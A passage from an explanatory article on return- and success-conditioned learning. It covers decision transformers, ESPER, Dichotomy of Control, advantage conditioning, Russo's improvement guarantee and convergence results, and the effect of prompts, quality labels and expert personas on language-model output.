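2. The environment is nearly deterministic. For each state and action there is a usual reward and next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
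3. The target falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in a decision transformer.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a task of H steps, some choice of target then gives a policy whose average return falls short of the best possible by at most

ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

The policy is optimal if ε is zero, the user asks for the best return achievable from the starting state, and the record contains that return. With even a little randomness, the bound depends heavily on how rare the target is. In a ten-step task where ε is 0.001 and a tenth of the trajectories reach the target, the loss is at most 1.3 out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in a hundred does, the bound rises to 10.3, which is more than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing.

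Such losses can happen when one action always returns 0.99 and another returns 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. A policy asked for 1 always chooses the second action. Asking for 0.99 instead solves this problem, but in another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, asking for a different return doesn't help because the only alternative is 0. One action returns 1 in 99% of cases and the other in 1%, but the recorded players chose the better action only 1% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes, since 0.01 × 0.99 equals 0.99 × 0.01. A policy asked for 1 chooses each action half the time and gets an average return of 0.5. This is still far better than the players' average of about 0.02, and the next section covers Russo's guarantee about improvements of this kind.

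Methods based on dynamic programming do not need the environment to be nearly deterministic, because they estimate an action's value from its reward and the value of the states it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. They also avoid a problem that return conditioning has even without luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which return conditioning favours the better first action only if the target is a return that the recorded players almost never reached. With 20 steps, fewer than one trajectory in ten billion reaches such a return. Dynamic programming needs the record to cover the individual steps, but no single trajectory has to get them all right.

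The right target return is also hard to guess in practice. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a plain return-conditioned policy on simulated robots, with targets set at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. On data from a mediocre HalfCheetah demonstrator, raising the target from 70% to 110% cut the score from 43.1 to 25.5. On Hopper data that included expert attempts, the same change raised the score from 65.0 to 106.5. This fits the first condition, since asking for an expert's return is risky when the data contains no expert attempts.

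### The same error in control as inference

Return conditioning is one case of an older idea, control as inference, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Control as inference adds to the task description an imaginary event, "success", whose probability rises exponentially with the reward. The agent chooses its actions by computing what it would probably have done if it had succeeded.

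In the gambling game, let the probability of success be e^(payoff − 5), where subtracting 5 keeps it from exceeding 1. If the agent has no initial preference among the actions, conditioning on success gives

P(a | success) ∝ average of e^payoff for action a

A payoff of 5 has a weight of about 148, and a payoff of 1 has a weight of about 2.7, so the chance of winning 5 outweighs everything else. The possible loss of 15 adds a tiny amount to the large gamble's weight rather than reducing it.

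Levine's tutorial traces the problem to conditioning on success, which changes the assumed behaviour of the environment as well as the agent's own. It replaces P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, a, success), where s′ is the next state, so the agent plans as though it will be lucky. The remedy is to keep the environment's probabilities at their true values and change only the action probabilities. In a one-step game, each action's weight is then e raised to its average payoff, instead of the average of e raised to the payoff.

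| Method | Large gamble | Small gamble | Safe action | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition everything on success | 94.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | −4.75 |
| Keep the environment's true odds | 0.2% | 2.9% | 96.8% | 0.88 |

The second agent still gambles occasionally because this version of the method balances a higher payoff against staying close to the agent's initial preferences, which were equal across actions. Larger differences between the payoffs would bring it closer to always choosing the safe action.

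The remedy needs the environment's true odds, or a good estimate of them. A decision transformer can't hold those odds fixed because it has no separate model of the environment, so the repairs proposed for it change what the user asks for instead.

### ESPER: asking for an average

Paster and colleagues' own repair, ESPER, groups trajectories by how the agent behaved and labels each one with the average return of its group. Training has three stages:

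1. One network assigns every trajectory to a group, and a second network uses the group to help predict the next state. The first network adjusts the groups so that they do not help with this prediction, which removes information about luck. It also has to make the groups useful for predicting the agent's actions, because otherwise it could put every trajectory into a single group.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
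3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average, which takes the place of the return that the trajectory really earned.

In the gambling game, a suitable grouping puts all the plays of one action together, both wins and losses. The labels are then −5, −2.5 and 1, and a policy asked for a return of 1 always takes the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and CQL on the gambling game and two harder tasks. CQL estimates the value of each action and deliberately gives low estimates to actions that the recorded data does not support. In Connect Four, the opponent usually played optimally but had a 20% chance of not placing a piece in the rightmost column. In a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent won by making a tile worth 128. The best possible average return was 1 in each task.

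| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three training runs, with the best target chosen for each return-conditioned method. The decision transformer's −0.02 in the gambling game is compatible with the calculated −0.17, since its standard deviation across runs was 0.24.

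In Connect Four, the return-conditioned agent sometimes played as though the opponent would neglect the rightmost column. Many recorded wins had probably depended on that mistake, and a policy conditioned on winning imitates those wins. In the game 2048, Paster and colleagues found that ESPER separated expert trajectories from random ones, whereas a return-conditioned agent treated lucky and skilful wins alike.

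CQL solved the gambling game but did worse than the decision transformer in Connect Four. Estimating values avoids the error about luck in principle, but the estimates may be poor in a complicated task. The tasks also favour ESPER, because Paster and colleagues designed all three to make luck matter. The results show that the error can be serious and that ESPER can correct it, but not how common the error is in other records.

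### Dichotomy of Control: asking for a kind of behaviour

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, criticise ESPER on two grounds. First, ESPER's second network predicts only next states, so the method does not account for luck that affects only the reward. Second, groups that behave differently may have the same average return. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right with equal success, a policy that receives only their shared average cannot distinguish between the two.

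In their example of handling luck badly, one action gives a reward of 100 with 1% probability and nothing otherwise, while the other always gives 10. A policy asked for a return of 100 takes the first action and earns 1 on average.

Yang and colleagues replace the target return with a code z, a set of numbers that a network computes from the whole trajectory, including what happened later. The code may describe what the agent went on to do, but it must not contain any information about how the environment's chances fell. Formally, for each reward r and next state s′,

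MI(r; z | history, s, a) = 0 and MI(s′; z | history, s, a) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. Here it is zero when the code adds no information about the reward or next state beyond what the history, state and action already provide. This is close to the condition in Paster and colleagues' theorem, with rewards included.

Earlier methods also encoded the future, but they limited the total information in the code without separating actions from luck. Yang and colleagues argue that no such limit works well. A strict limit removes information about the agent's behaviour, so the policy cannot learn distinct ways of acting, while a loose one leaves in information about luck.

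A user can't easily tell which codes go with high returns, so Yang and colleagues train another network to predict the average return for each code. Before the agent acts, the program samples many codes that are plausible for the starting state and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted average. In their two-action example, the code can record which action the player took but not whether the 1% chance came up, so the predicted averages are 1 and 10.

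Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are consistent, meaning that a policy's average return matches the return predicted from its code. They also report much better results than a decision transformer in environments with very random rewards and transitions. In practice, networks trained on finite data satisfy the two constraints only approximately, and any information about luck left in the code can bring back the original error.

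### Asking for a high estimated value

Other methods keep a numerical target but replace the recorded return with an estimated Q-value. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following some policy.

Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, QDT, that uses estimated optimal Q-values to relabel recorded returns before training a decision transformer on them. If accurate Q-values replaced every return in the gambling game, each play would be labelled with its action's true average return, and a policy asked for a return of 1 would always choose the safe action. To remove the effect of luck, the relabelling has to lower the returns of lucky attempts as well as raise those of unlucky ones.

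Researchers have mostly used such labels to solve a different problem, called stitching. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two recorded journeys. One starts at A, passes through C and ends in the wrong place, and the other starts at B, passes through C and reaches the goal. An agent starting at A could reach the goal through C. But no recorded journey goes from A to the goal, so a policy that conditions on reaching the goal has no example to follow at A and may go elsewhere.

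Lei and colleagues instead condition on the estimated probability of reaching the goal after each action. At A, this probability is one half for heading to C, because one of the two recorded journeys through C succeeded, and zero for the alternative. An agent asked for the higher value therefore heads to C. The estimate reflects what the recorded travellers did after C, and an agent that always turned towards the goal there would succeed more than half the time.

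A method can solve the stitching problem without solving the problem of luck. Liu and colleagues' method, R²CSL, sets the target at each step to the highest return-to-go recorded for the current state. On nine datasets of simulated robots, its total score was between 588 and 602, compared with 524 for plain return conditioning with the best single target setting. Those robots are nearly deterministic, so the agent can usually repeat a high recorded return. In the gambling game, however, the highest recorded return is 5, and a policy with that target would always take the large gamble.

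### Advantage conditioning

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what one would expect from the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy. In the gambling game, V is −2.17 for the recorded players. The advantage is −2.83 for the large gamble, −0.33 for the small gamble and 3.17 for the safe action. A policy asked for an action with a positive advantage therefore always chooses the safe action.

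*ACT* (2023) applies this to a decision transformer and illustrates it with a walk beside a cliff. The shortest path to the goal runs along the edge, where the walker may fall. Some recorded attempts survived that path and earned the highest returns, so an ordinary decision transformer keeps heading along the edge. Advantage-based labels average over the falls as well, so they don't reward an occasional safe crossing as if it were typical.

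Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that developed the π models described earlier, used advantage conditioning for π*0.6 in 2025. One network learns to predict, from the current situation, how well an attempt will go. The developers use its predictions to label recorded actions as better or worse than expected, then train the robot's policy on all the actions with these labels. When the robot is running, they give the policy the "better" label so that it produces actions of that kind. The policy can thus also learn from failed attempts.

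Such labels remove more or less luck depending on how the developers estimate the advantage. Suppose they used the payoff from a single play instead of the average, and labelled a play positive if its payoff exceeded −2.17. Every winning gamble would count as positive. A policy asked for positive plays would take the large gamble a quarter of the time, the small gamble a quarter of the time and the safe action half the time, and its true average would be −1.38. Replacing some of the real outcomes with a learned value network's estimates leaves less luck in the labels but more of the network's errors.

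More accurate averages do not correct for a hidden confounder. The hospital's pooled recovery rates already average over individual luck, yet an agent that asked for the higher rate would still give everyone the weaker drug. Averaging removes the effect of a gambling machine's coin toss because the toss is independent of the player's choice, but it does not remove the effect of severity, which influenced the doctor's choice.

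## What imitating successes does guarantee, and where the guarantee stops

Asking for a high return can make an agent copy lucky gambles, but imitating successes comes with a guarantee when success is a yes-or-no outcome and is what the user wants. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that a policy copying only the actions from successful attempts succeeds at least as often as the policy that produced the record, even in a random environment. The theorem assumes that the learner has the action probabilities exactly right and observes whatever the recorded policy used to choose its actions.

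Language model developers use success conditioning widely. In a method called STaR, for instance, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

### Why the success rate cannot fall

Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. Let Q(s, a) be its success rate after taking that action there, and V(s) its success rate from s averaged over all its actions. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among the successful attempts that pass through s is

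π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Imitating successful trajectories produces the success-conditioned policy. An action that succeeds twice as often as the average becomes twice as likely, and an action that never succeeds is never chosen.

In a one-step task, the new success rate is the sum of π₊(a) × Q(a) over all actions. Substituting the formula for π₊ gives the average of Q² divided by the average of Q, where both averages use the old probabilities. The average of Q² is never less than the square of the average of Q, so the new rate is never less than the average of Q, which is the old rate.

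In a longer task, the same argument applies to each state separately. If the agent follows the new policy for one action and the old policy after that, its success rate from that state is at least as high as before. Using the new policy for the later actions too cannot lower the success rate, because the same argument applies to them.

This argument still holds when the environment is random, because Q already averages over good and bad luck. Successful attempts are luckier than average, and Russo warns against confusing the states they pass through with the states the new policy will reach. The new policy copies the actions and cannot reproduce the luck, but it still does no worse than the old one.

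### How far one round moves the policy

The guarantee allows for very small improvements. In Russo's example, one arm of a bandit succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Half of all pulls succeed. Among the successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so these become the new probabilities. The new success rate is

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

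The gain is 0.00005, which is 1% of what the agent would gain by always pulling the better arm.

Russo explains the size of the gain with a quantity he calls action-influence. It measures how much the success rate varies with the behaviour policy's choice of action: the standard deviation of Q divided by its average, squared. In the bandit it is (0.005 / 0.5)², or 0.0001. Russo proves that at every state two other quantities are exactly equal to it. One is the relative improvement from taking one action under the new policy, here 0.00005 / 0.5. The other is the size of the change in policy, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

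χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

For the bandit, this is 2 × 0.005² / 0.5, again 0.0001. Over several steps, the true relative improvement is at least as large as the action-influence at the starting state.

Action-influence can also be large. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, players seldom chose the much better action, and one round raises the success rate from about 2% to 50%.

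Many reinforcement learning algorithms look for the best change to a policy within a trust region, which is a limit on how far one update may move. Russo proves that success conditioning does this too, by picking the policy with the largest estimated improvement among all those whose chi-squared divergence from the old policy is no greater than the action-influence. The estimate assumes that the agent will keep visiting the same states as before. The divergence and the action-influence are both totals over the states that successful attempts passed through, so the limit is determined by the data and the designer doesn't have to tune it.

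Because the formula for χ² divides by the old probability, this trust region allows little movement towards rare actions. Under the update rule, one round multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/V, since no success rate can exceed 1. If half of all attempts succeed, an action that always succeeds but that the behaviour policy takes once in a thousand tries will rise to two in a thousand.

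Russo therefore calls success conditioning conservative, and argues that when it fails, it hardly changes the policy, which makes the failure visible. A developer can measure the change by comparing the old and new policies on the successful trajectories already collected, without running the new one.

A trained network only approximates π₊. Russo shows that, for tasks in which the state and action determine the next state, such as writing text one token at a time, the network's success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the network's excess prediction loss over a whole trajectory. An excess loss of 0.02 allows a difference of 10 percentage points, which could easily cancel a gain like the one in the bandit. The bound is looser in random environments, because the successful attempts may have passed through states that the new policy reaches less often.

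### A high return is a different objective

The gambling game is consistent with the theorem, which is about the chance of success. Success in that game meant receiving exactly 5, and the policy asked for a return of 5 received it in one play in two, compared with one in six for the players it learned from. Its average payoff was lower than theirs, −5 compared with −2.17, but the theorem doesn't cover average payoff under this definition of success.

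Russo shows how to define success so that the guarantee applies to the average payoff. The developer rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling game, −15 becomes 0, 5 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0.8, so 80% of the plays that paid 1 would count as successes. Each action's success rate then equals its rescaled average payoff, so raising the success rate also raises the average payoff.

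| Definition of success | Success rate, before and after | Average payoff, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Return of exactly 5 | 16.7% → 50% | −2.17 → −5 |
| Return of exactly 1 | 50% → 83.3% | −2.17 → −0.17 |
| Random label based on the rescaled return | 64.2% → 66.5% | −2.17 → −1.69 |

The rescaled labels guarantee an improvement in the average payoff, but asking for a return of 1 improved it over four times as much. Russo gives a formula for such comparisons. The gain from a substitute definition of success, relative to the gain from the rescaled labels, is

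√(substitute's action-influence / rescaled labels' action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between each action's value by the true measure and its value by the substitute. For a target of 1, it is 0.995, because the order and spacing of the three actions are nearly the same by both measures. The target also separates the actions more sharply, with an action-influence of 0.67 compared with 0.04. For a target of 5, the correlation is −0.81, so the sharper separation pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

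Return thresholds, which count an attempt as a success if its return exceeds some level, involve the same trade-off. Russo illustrates this with 100 arms that the behaviour policy pulls equally often. Ninety-nine of them have an average return of 0.5, with individual returns usually close to 0 or 1. The remaining arm returns about 0.9 nearly every time. To simplify his example slightly, suppose the 99 ordinary arms are identical and lie in the middle of his range. With the rescaled labels, one round raises the good arm's share of pulls from 1% to 1.8%. With a threshold of 0.75, its share rises to 2.9%, because the good arm nearly always exceeds the threshold and the others do so only a third of the time. With a threshold of 0.99, its share falls to 0.2%, because the good arm seldom returns that much and the ordinary arms sometimes do.

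A moderately high threshold can therefore speed up learning. But finding the point where it starts to do harm requires knowing how the actions' payoffs are distributed, and success conditioning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Later actions assumed to be average

Even when success is defined correctly, success conditioning can make an agent more likely to choose the wrong first action in a plan. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later.

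The best plan is to play three diamonds. But suppose that the players in the record chose every card at random. After a first diamond, a player had only a one in four chance of choosing the other two correctly, so a first heart won twice as often as a first diamond. A first diamond therefore accounts for a third of the wins:

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

A success-conditioned agent now starts with a diamond a third of the time, while the random players did so half the time. Yet the agent always wins after a first diamond, because every recorded winner who started that way played two more. It chooses a first diamond less often than they did because of later mistakes that other players made but it would not.

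Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model predicts what will follow an action as though an average player from the record will make the later moves, although the agent built from the model plays better than that player. They compare this incoherence with self-delusion, but in the card game nothing is hidden, and the model is wrong about who will choose the later cards.

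The overall success rate still rises, as Russo's theorem requires, because perfect play after a first diamond outweighs the worse choice of first card. If the agent then plays many games and a new model learns from the games the agent won, the choice of first card starts to improve too.

| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| After one round | 1/3 | 2/3 |
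| After two rounds | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After three rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After four rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

In the second round the record contains only games by an agent that always follows a first diamond correctly. A first diamond now wins every time and a first heart still wins half the time, so the odds of starting with a diamond double with each further round. More games by random players would not have this effect, because in those games a first diamond would still win a quarter of the time.

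### Repeating the update

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds lead to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. Their proof describes the limit in terms of the best fixed sequence of actions. This description fits the card game, but not tasks in which the best second action depends on the random outcome of the first.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves convergence without this restriction, and without requiring the starting policy to try every action. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a similar result for an algorithm that, as Brun and Sun explain, makes the same update. The 2021 theorem requires the starting policy to give every action some probability.

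Brun and Sun's theorem guarantees the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes took. The update multiplies old probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. If no one in the card game's record had ever started with a diamond, the agent would win half its games no matter how many rounds of updates it went through. The agent also can't improve in a state from which the starting policy never succeeds, because there are no successes there to imitate.

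Convergence can be slow as well. In a one-step task, k rounds give each action a probability proportional to

starting probability × (success rate)ᵏ

In Russo's bandit, the odds in favour of the better arm therefore grow by only about 2% in each round (a factor of 0.505/0.495). The agent needs 230 rounds to pull the better arm 99% of the time. An agent that compared the two success rates directly could switch at once. For tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun's bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of the accuracy required, and that power can be arbitrarily large. These are worst-case limits, and Brun and Sun note that typical tasks may need fewer rounds. They also see the slowness as partly an advantage, because the policy changes gradually and keeps trying every action it started with.

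That last property holds only for exact updates. Suppose the policy takes a valuable action once in a thousand attempts, and the developer collects 500 attempts per round. About 61% of batches will not contain the action, and a learner that copied the observed frequencies from such a batch would never take it again. Russo raises a similar concern, that progress could stall if the policy settles on a poor set of actions, because nothing in the method forces the policy to explore.

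The opposite approach is to collect new attempts after every small training step. Russo shows that each step then points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. Fully fitting π₊ before collecting more attempts makes better use of each batch, which matters when running or judging an attempt takes a lot of time or money.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining in the game of noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for wins against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it twice on games it had played. A win scored 1 and a draw ½. They measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's predicted moves with and without the request for a win.

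| Model asked for a win | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| Retrained once | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Retrained twice | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose each time, but incoherence fell and then rose again, ending slightly higher than it started for the player moving first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit, but it means the experiment gives little direct evidence that lower incoherence caused the better play. The model also improved at moving second, although it moved first in all the retraining games, so some of the gain may come from further training on the game. A score of 0.8325 is modest against a random opponent, whom a careful player moving first will nearly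 always beat.

### Several goals at once

The convergence results assume that the agent aims for the same outcome in every round. Many systems can instead be given different goals, and their developers label each attempt with the outcome it reached, so a failed attempt at one goal becomes an example of reaching another. This relabeling makes use of every attempt, but it can make the agent worse over repeated rounds.

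*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two goals, two actions and a single step. Each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40%. Each goal comes up half the time, and the agent starts by always choosing the right action for the goal it receives. It therefore succeeds in 60% of its attempts.

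Now relabel the attempts by outcome and train on them. Of the attempts that reached the first goal, 60% used the first action and 40% got there by luck with the second. The retrained agent copies these proportions, so its success rate is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Further rounds leave it at 52%. If the actions always reached their own goals, no lucky attempts would enter the data and the agent would stay perfect.

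Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain such failures by splitting each round into two steps. The first step pools the attempts, which averages the policies for the different goals. The second selects attempts by outcome, which improves on this average, in line with Russo's theorem. In the example above, the pooled policy chooses each action half the time, so pooling lowers the rate of reaching a given goal from 60% to 50%, and selection raises it only to 52%. In another bandit, Eysenbach and colleagues found that one round made the agent about 13% worse.

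If the user cares about only one outcome, asking for that outcome every time the agent collects data solves the problem. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second model to predict actions without knowing the goal. They divide the first model's probabilities by the second's to isolate the effect of the goal, then apply this ratio to the agent's previous policy for that goal. With this correction, the perfect agent in the example would stay perfect.

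The correction produced a median improvement of only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues changed the tasks to make some actions much more common than others, and 62% when they did the same with goals. They suggest that existing benchmarks may have hidden the problem because their data is close to uniform.

### When the demonstrator knew more than the learner

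Hidden information breaks the guarantee even with one goal, a correct definition of success and unlimited data. Suppose a demonstrator can take a risky action or a safe one. The risky action works on half of all occasions, and the demonstrator can tell which ones. The safe action has a 60% chance of working on every occasion. The demonstrator takes the risky action when it will work and the safe one otherwise, so the success rate is ½ × 100% + ½ × 60% = 80%.

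A learner that cannot tell when the risky action will work sees a record in which it never failed. Out of 100 attempts, 50 risky ones and 30 safe ones succeeded, so a success-conditioned policy takes the risky action in 50 out of 80 cases. But the action works only half the time when the learner takes it without knowing whether it will work.

| Policy | Takes the risky action | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
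| Informed demonstrator | 50%, only when it will work | 80% |
| Uninformed clone | 50% | 55% |
| Uninformed success-conditioned policy | 62.5% | 53.75% |
| Always safe | 0% | 60% |

As in the highway example, the clone performs well below the demonstrator. Training only on the successes makes it worse, because they include all of the risky attempts but only some of the safe ones. The learner would do best never to take the risky action, even though it always succeeded in the demonstrations.

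Russo's formula, applied to this record, predicts that success will rise from 80% to 85%. The prediction is wrong because it uses the risky action's recorded success rate, P(success | risky) = 100%, when the learner needs P(success | do(risky)) = 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the behaviour policy depends only on a state the learner can see. If the learner could see which occasions were favourable, success conditioning would leave the demonstrator's policy unchanged and the success rate would stay at 80%.

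The example limits Russo's claim that failures are easy to notice. The chi-squared divergence between the clone and the success-conditioned policy is 0.0625, which a developer would read as a 6.25% relative improvement. In deployment, the success rate instead drops from 55% to 53.75%. The check is reliable only if the recorded success rates match the rates an agent would get by taking those actions itself.

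Records from many people also hide who was acting. Russo notes that the state must then include the full history, because a person's earlier actions help to predict their later ones. With the history included, not knowing who was acting need not break the guarantee. A model that opens like an expert may infer that an expert is playing and continue like one, which makes the inference correct. The risky action is different, because inferring that it will work has no effect on whether it does.

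Retraining on its own attempts would restore the guarantee for the uninformed learner, because its own choices do not depend on information it cannot observe. In its own record, the risky action succeeds 50% of the time and the safe one 60%, so each further round of success conditioning moves it towards the safe action. It overtakes the plain clone after three rounds and chooses the safe action 99% of the time after 29. As with the padlock, retraining corrects the false belief but does not supply the missing information, so the learner can approach a 60% success rate but not the demonstrator's 80%.

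## Prompting language models for good outcomes, and text that leaves out failures

A decision transformer receives its target as a number, but most of the text that language models learn from has no score attached. Users therefore describe the result they want in words. A prompt that begins "Here is a winning strategy" asks for the kind of text found in documents about strategies that won, and "written by a leading expert" asks for what such an author would write. If "good" stands for the added description, a model that has learned its training text perfectly gives each continuation a probability of

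P(text | prompt, good) = P(text | prompt) × P(good | text, prompt) / P(good | prompt)

This is the formula for a return-conditioned policy, with a description in place of the target return.

### When the description helps

The description in a prompt can improve the output only if the training text shows which documents fit it. Suppose the text contains 1,000 answers to a hard question. Experts wrote 100 of them and got 80 right, and other people wrote 900 and got 450 right. A model that reproduces these proportions is right 53% of the time. If every answer stated truthfully whether its author was an expert, asking for an expert would raise this to 80%. But suppose all the experts and 100 of the others call themselves experts, and nothing else in the text distinguishes them. If those 100 non-experts are right half the time, asking for an expert gives a correct answer 65% of the time (130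 out of 200).

A model can also infer expertise from vocabulary and style, though people without the expertise can imitate both. Douglas and colleagues expect models to show ability closer to average on tasks where no prompt can pick out competent agents. A later section covers the separate hazard of prompting for superhuman work.

The quality named in the prompt also has to come from what the author did. "Winning" describes a single result, which may have been luck. "Leading expert" describes a person whose reputation usually rests on many results, so it is closer to the averages that ESPER uses, although one lucky bet can make an investor famous. A prompt can make a model write like a doctor who has examined the patient, but it can't give the model the findings of an examination.

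### Five hundred firms that gamble

Suppose 500 firms stake everything on a gamble. Ten succeed and gain 20 million each, and the other 490 lose 1 million each. Another 500 firms follow a cautious plan and earn 1 million each. A model with a complete record of all 1,000 firms will always recommend the gamble when asked for the strategy of a hugely successful firm, because all ten such firms gambled. This is the same error about luck as in the earlier gambling game.

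Now suppose that nobody asks for great success, but writers describe all ten successful gambles and only ten of the failures. In the text, half of all gambles succeed, while the true rate is 2%. This is survivorship bias, the error that results when successes are more likely than failures to enter the record. It changes the odds of success by a fixed factor:

recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded / share of failures recorded)

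The true odds of success are 10 to 490, or 1 to 49. Writers covered every success but only one failure in 49, so the recorded odds are 49 times higher, or even. With ten times as many firms and the same reporting habits, the recorded odds would still be even.

| Record of the gamble | Firms | Success rate | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 500 | 2% | −0.58 million |
| As writers describe it | 20 | 50% | +9.5 million |

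The two errors need different remedies. With the complete record, asking for a high average result instead of a great success would lead to the cautious plan. The same request would still lead to the gamble if the model had only the writers' version, where the gamble appears to average 9.5 million and the cautious plan 1 million. Counting each recorded failure 49 times would correct the figures, but that requires knowing how many failures the writers left out.

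Text has an advantage over a set of trajectories because it can include statistics about cases that nobody described individually. But a model trained on text that includes the statistic that 98% of such gambles fail could give the correct figure when asked for the odds and still base a business plan on the success stories.

### Adding quality labels to the training text

Developers can label text by quality before training a model on it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They applied it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of code, which was then preceded by a marker for good or bad. When the model was in use, the prompt began with the "good" marker. Korbak and colleagues compare this to a decision transformer.

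The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training data. Separate experiments aimed to reduce offensive language, personal information and departures from a Python style guide. Adding labels reduced the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Labels also worked better when added from the start than when added halfway through. On personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with labels from the start and 0.0018 with labels added halfway, where lower is better.

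Korbak and colleagues also tried discarding the worst documents and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training the same. This reduced unwanted text about as well as labelling did, but in two of the three experiments it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. Labelled bad text can therefore be worth keeping, because a model can learn language from it and still avoid imitating it when prompted for good text. On a test of writing correct programs, however, discarding bad code did better than labelling it.

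These experiments met both conditions for a useful description. The scorers measured properties of the text itself, so the quality was visible in the text and did not depend on chance. A label such as "this plan made money" would be much less reliable. The same scorers also graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the scorers' errors.

### Flawed prompts and flawed code

A prompt can also lower the quality of the output by suggesting a careless author. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the Codex models, reports an early test that put three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems. The solutions were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code despite the earlier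 bugs helped only a little.

Unfamiliar input probably wasn't the cause, since the training data contained plenty of poor code. The growing gap fits the idea that larger models are better at predicting what a careless programmer would write next. The paper suggested labelling code by quality and asking for high-quality code. Korbak and colleagues later tried this with coding style.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much larger drop. Four models were given partly written programs to finish. When the unfinished code contained a potential bug, the share of correct programs on one benchmark fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. This is weaker evidence that the models were imitating a careless author, because they had to work around the bug to produce a correct program. The paper suggests that they may have overlooked the small change in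 the code. Both results come from models now several generations old.

### Do expert personas make models more accurate?

A persona is a role that a prompt assigns to a model, such as "You are an expert in biology". Recent tests provide little evidence that an expert persona makes answers more accurate.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, an expert persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks with moderately specialised expert personas. With very specialised ones, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

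Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, which sometimes cut accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. A favourite colour is hardly evidence of an author's skill, so this result suggests that personas do not work only as evidence of skill.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician's persona. On open-ended tasks marked out of ten by another language model, expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65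 and lowered scores for coding by the same amount.

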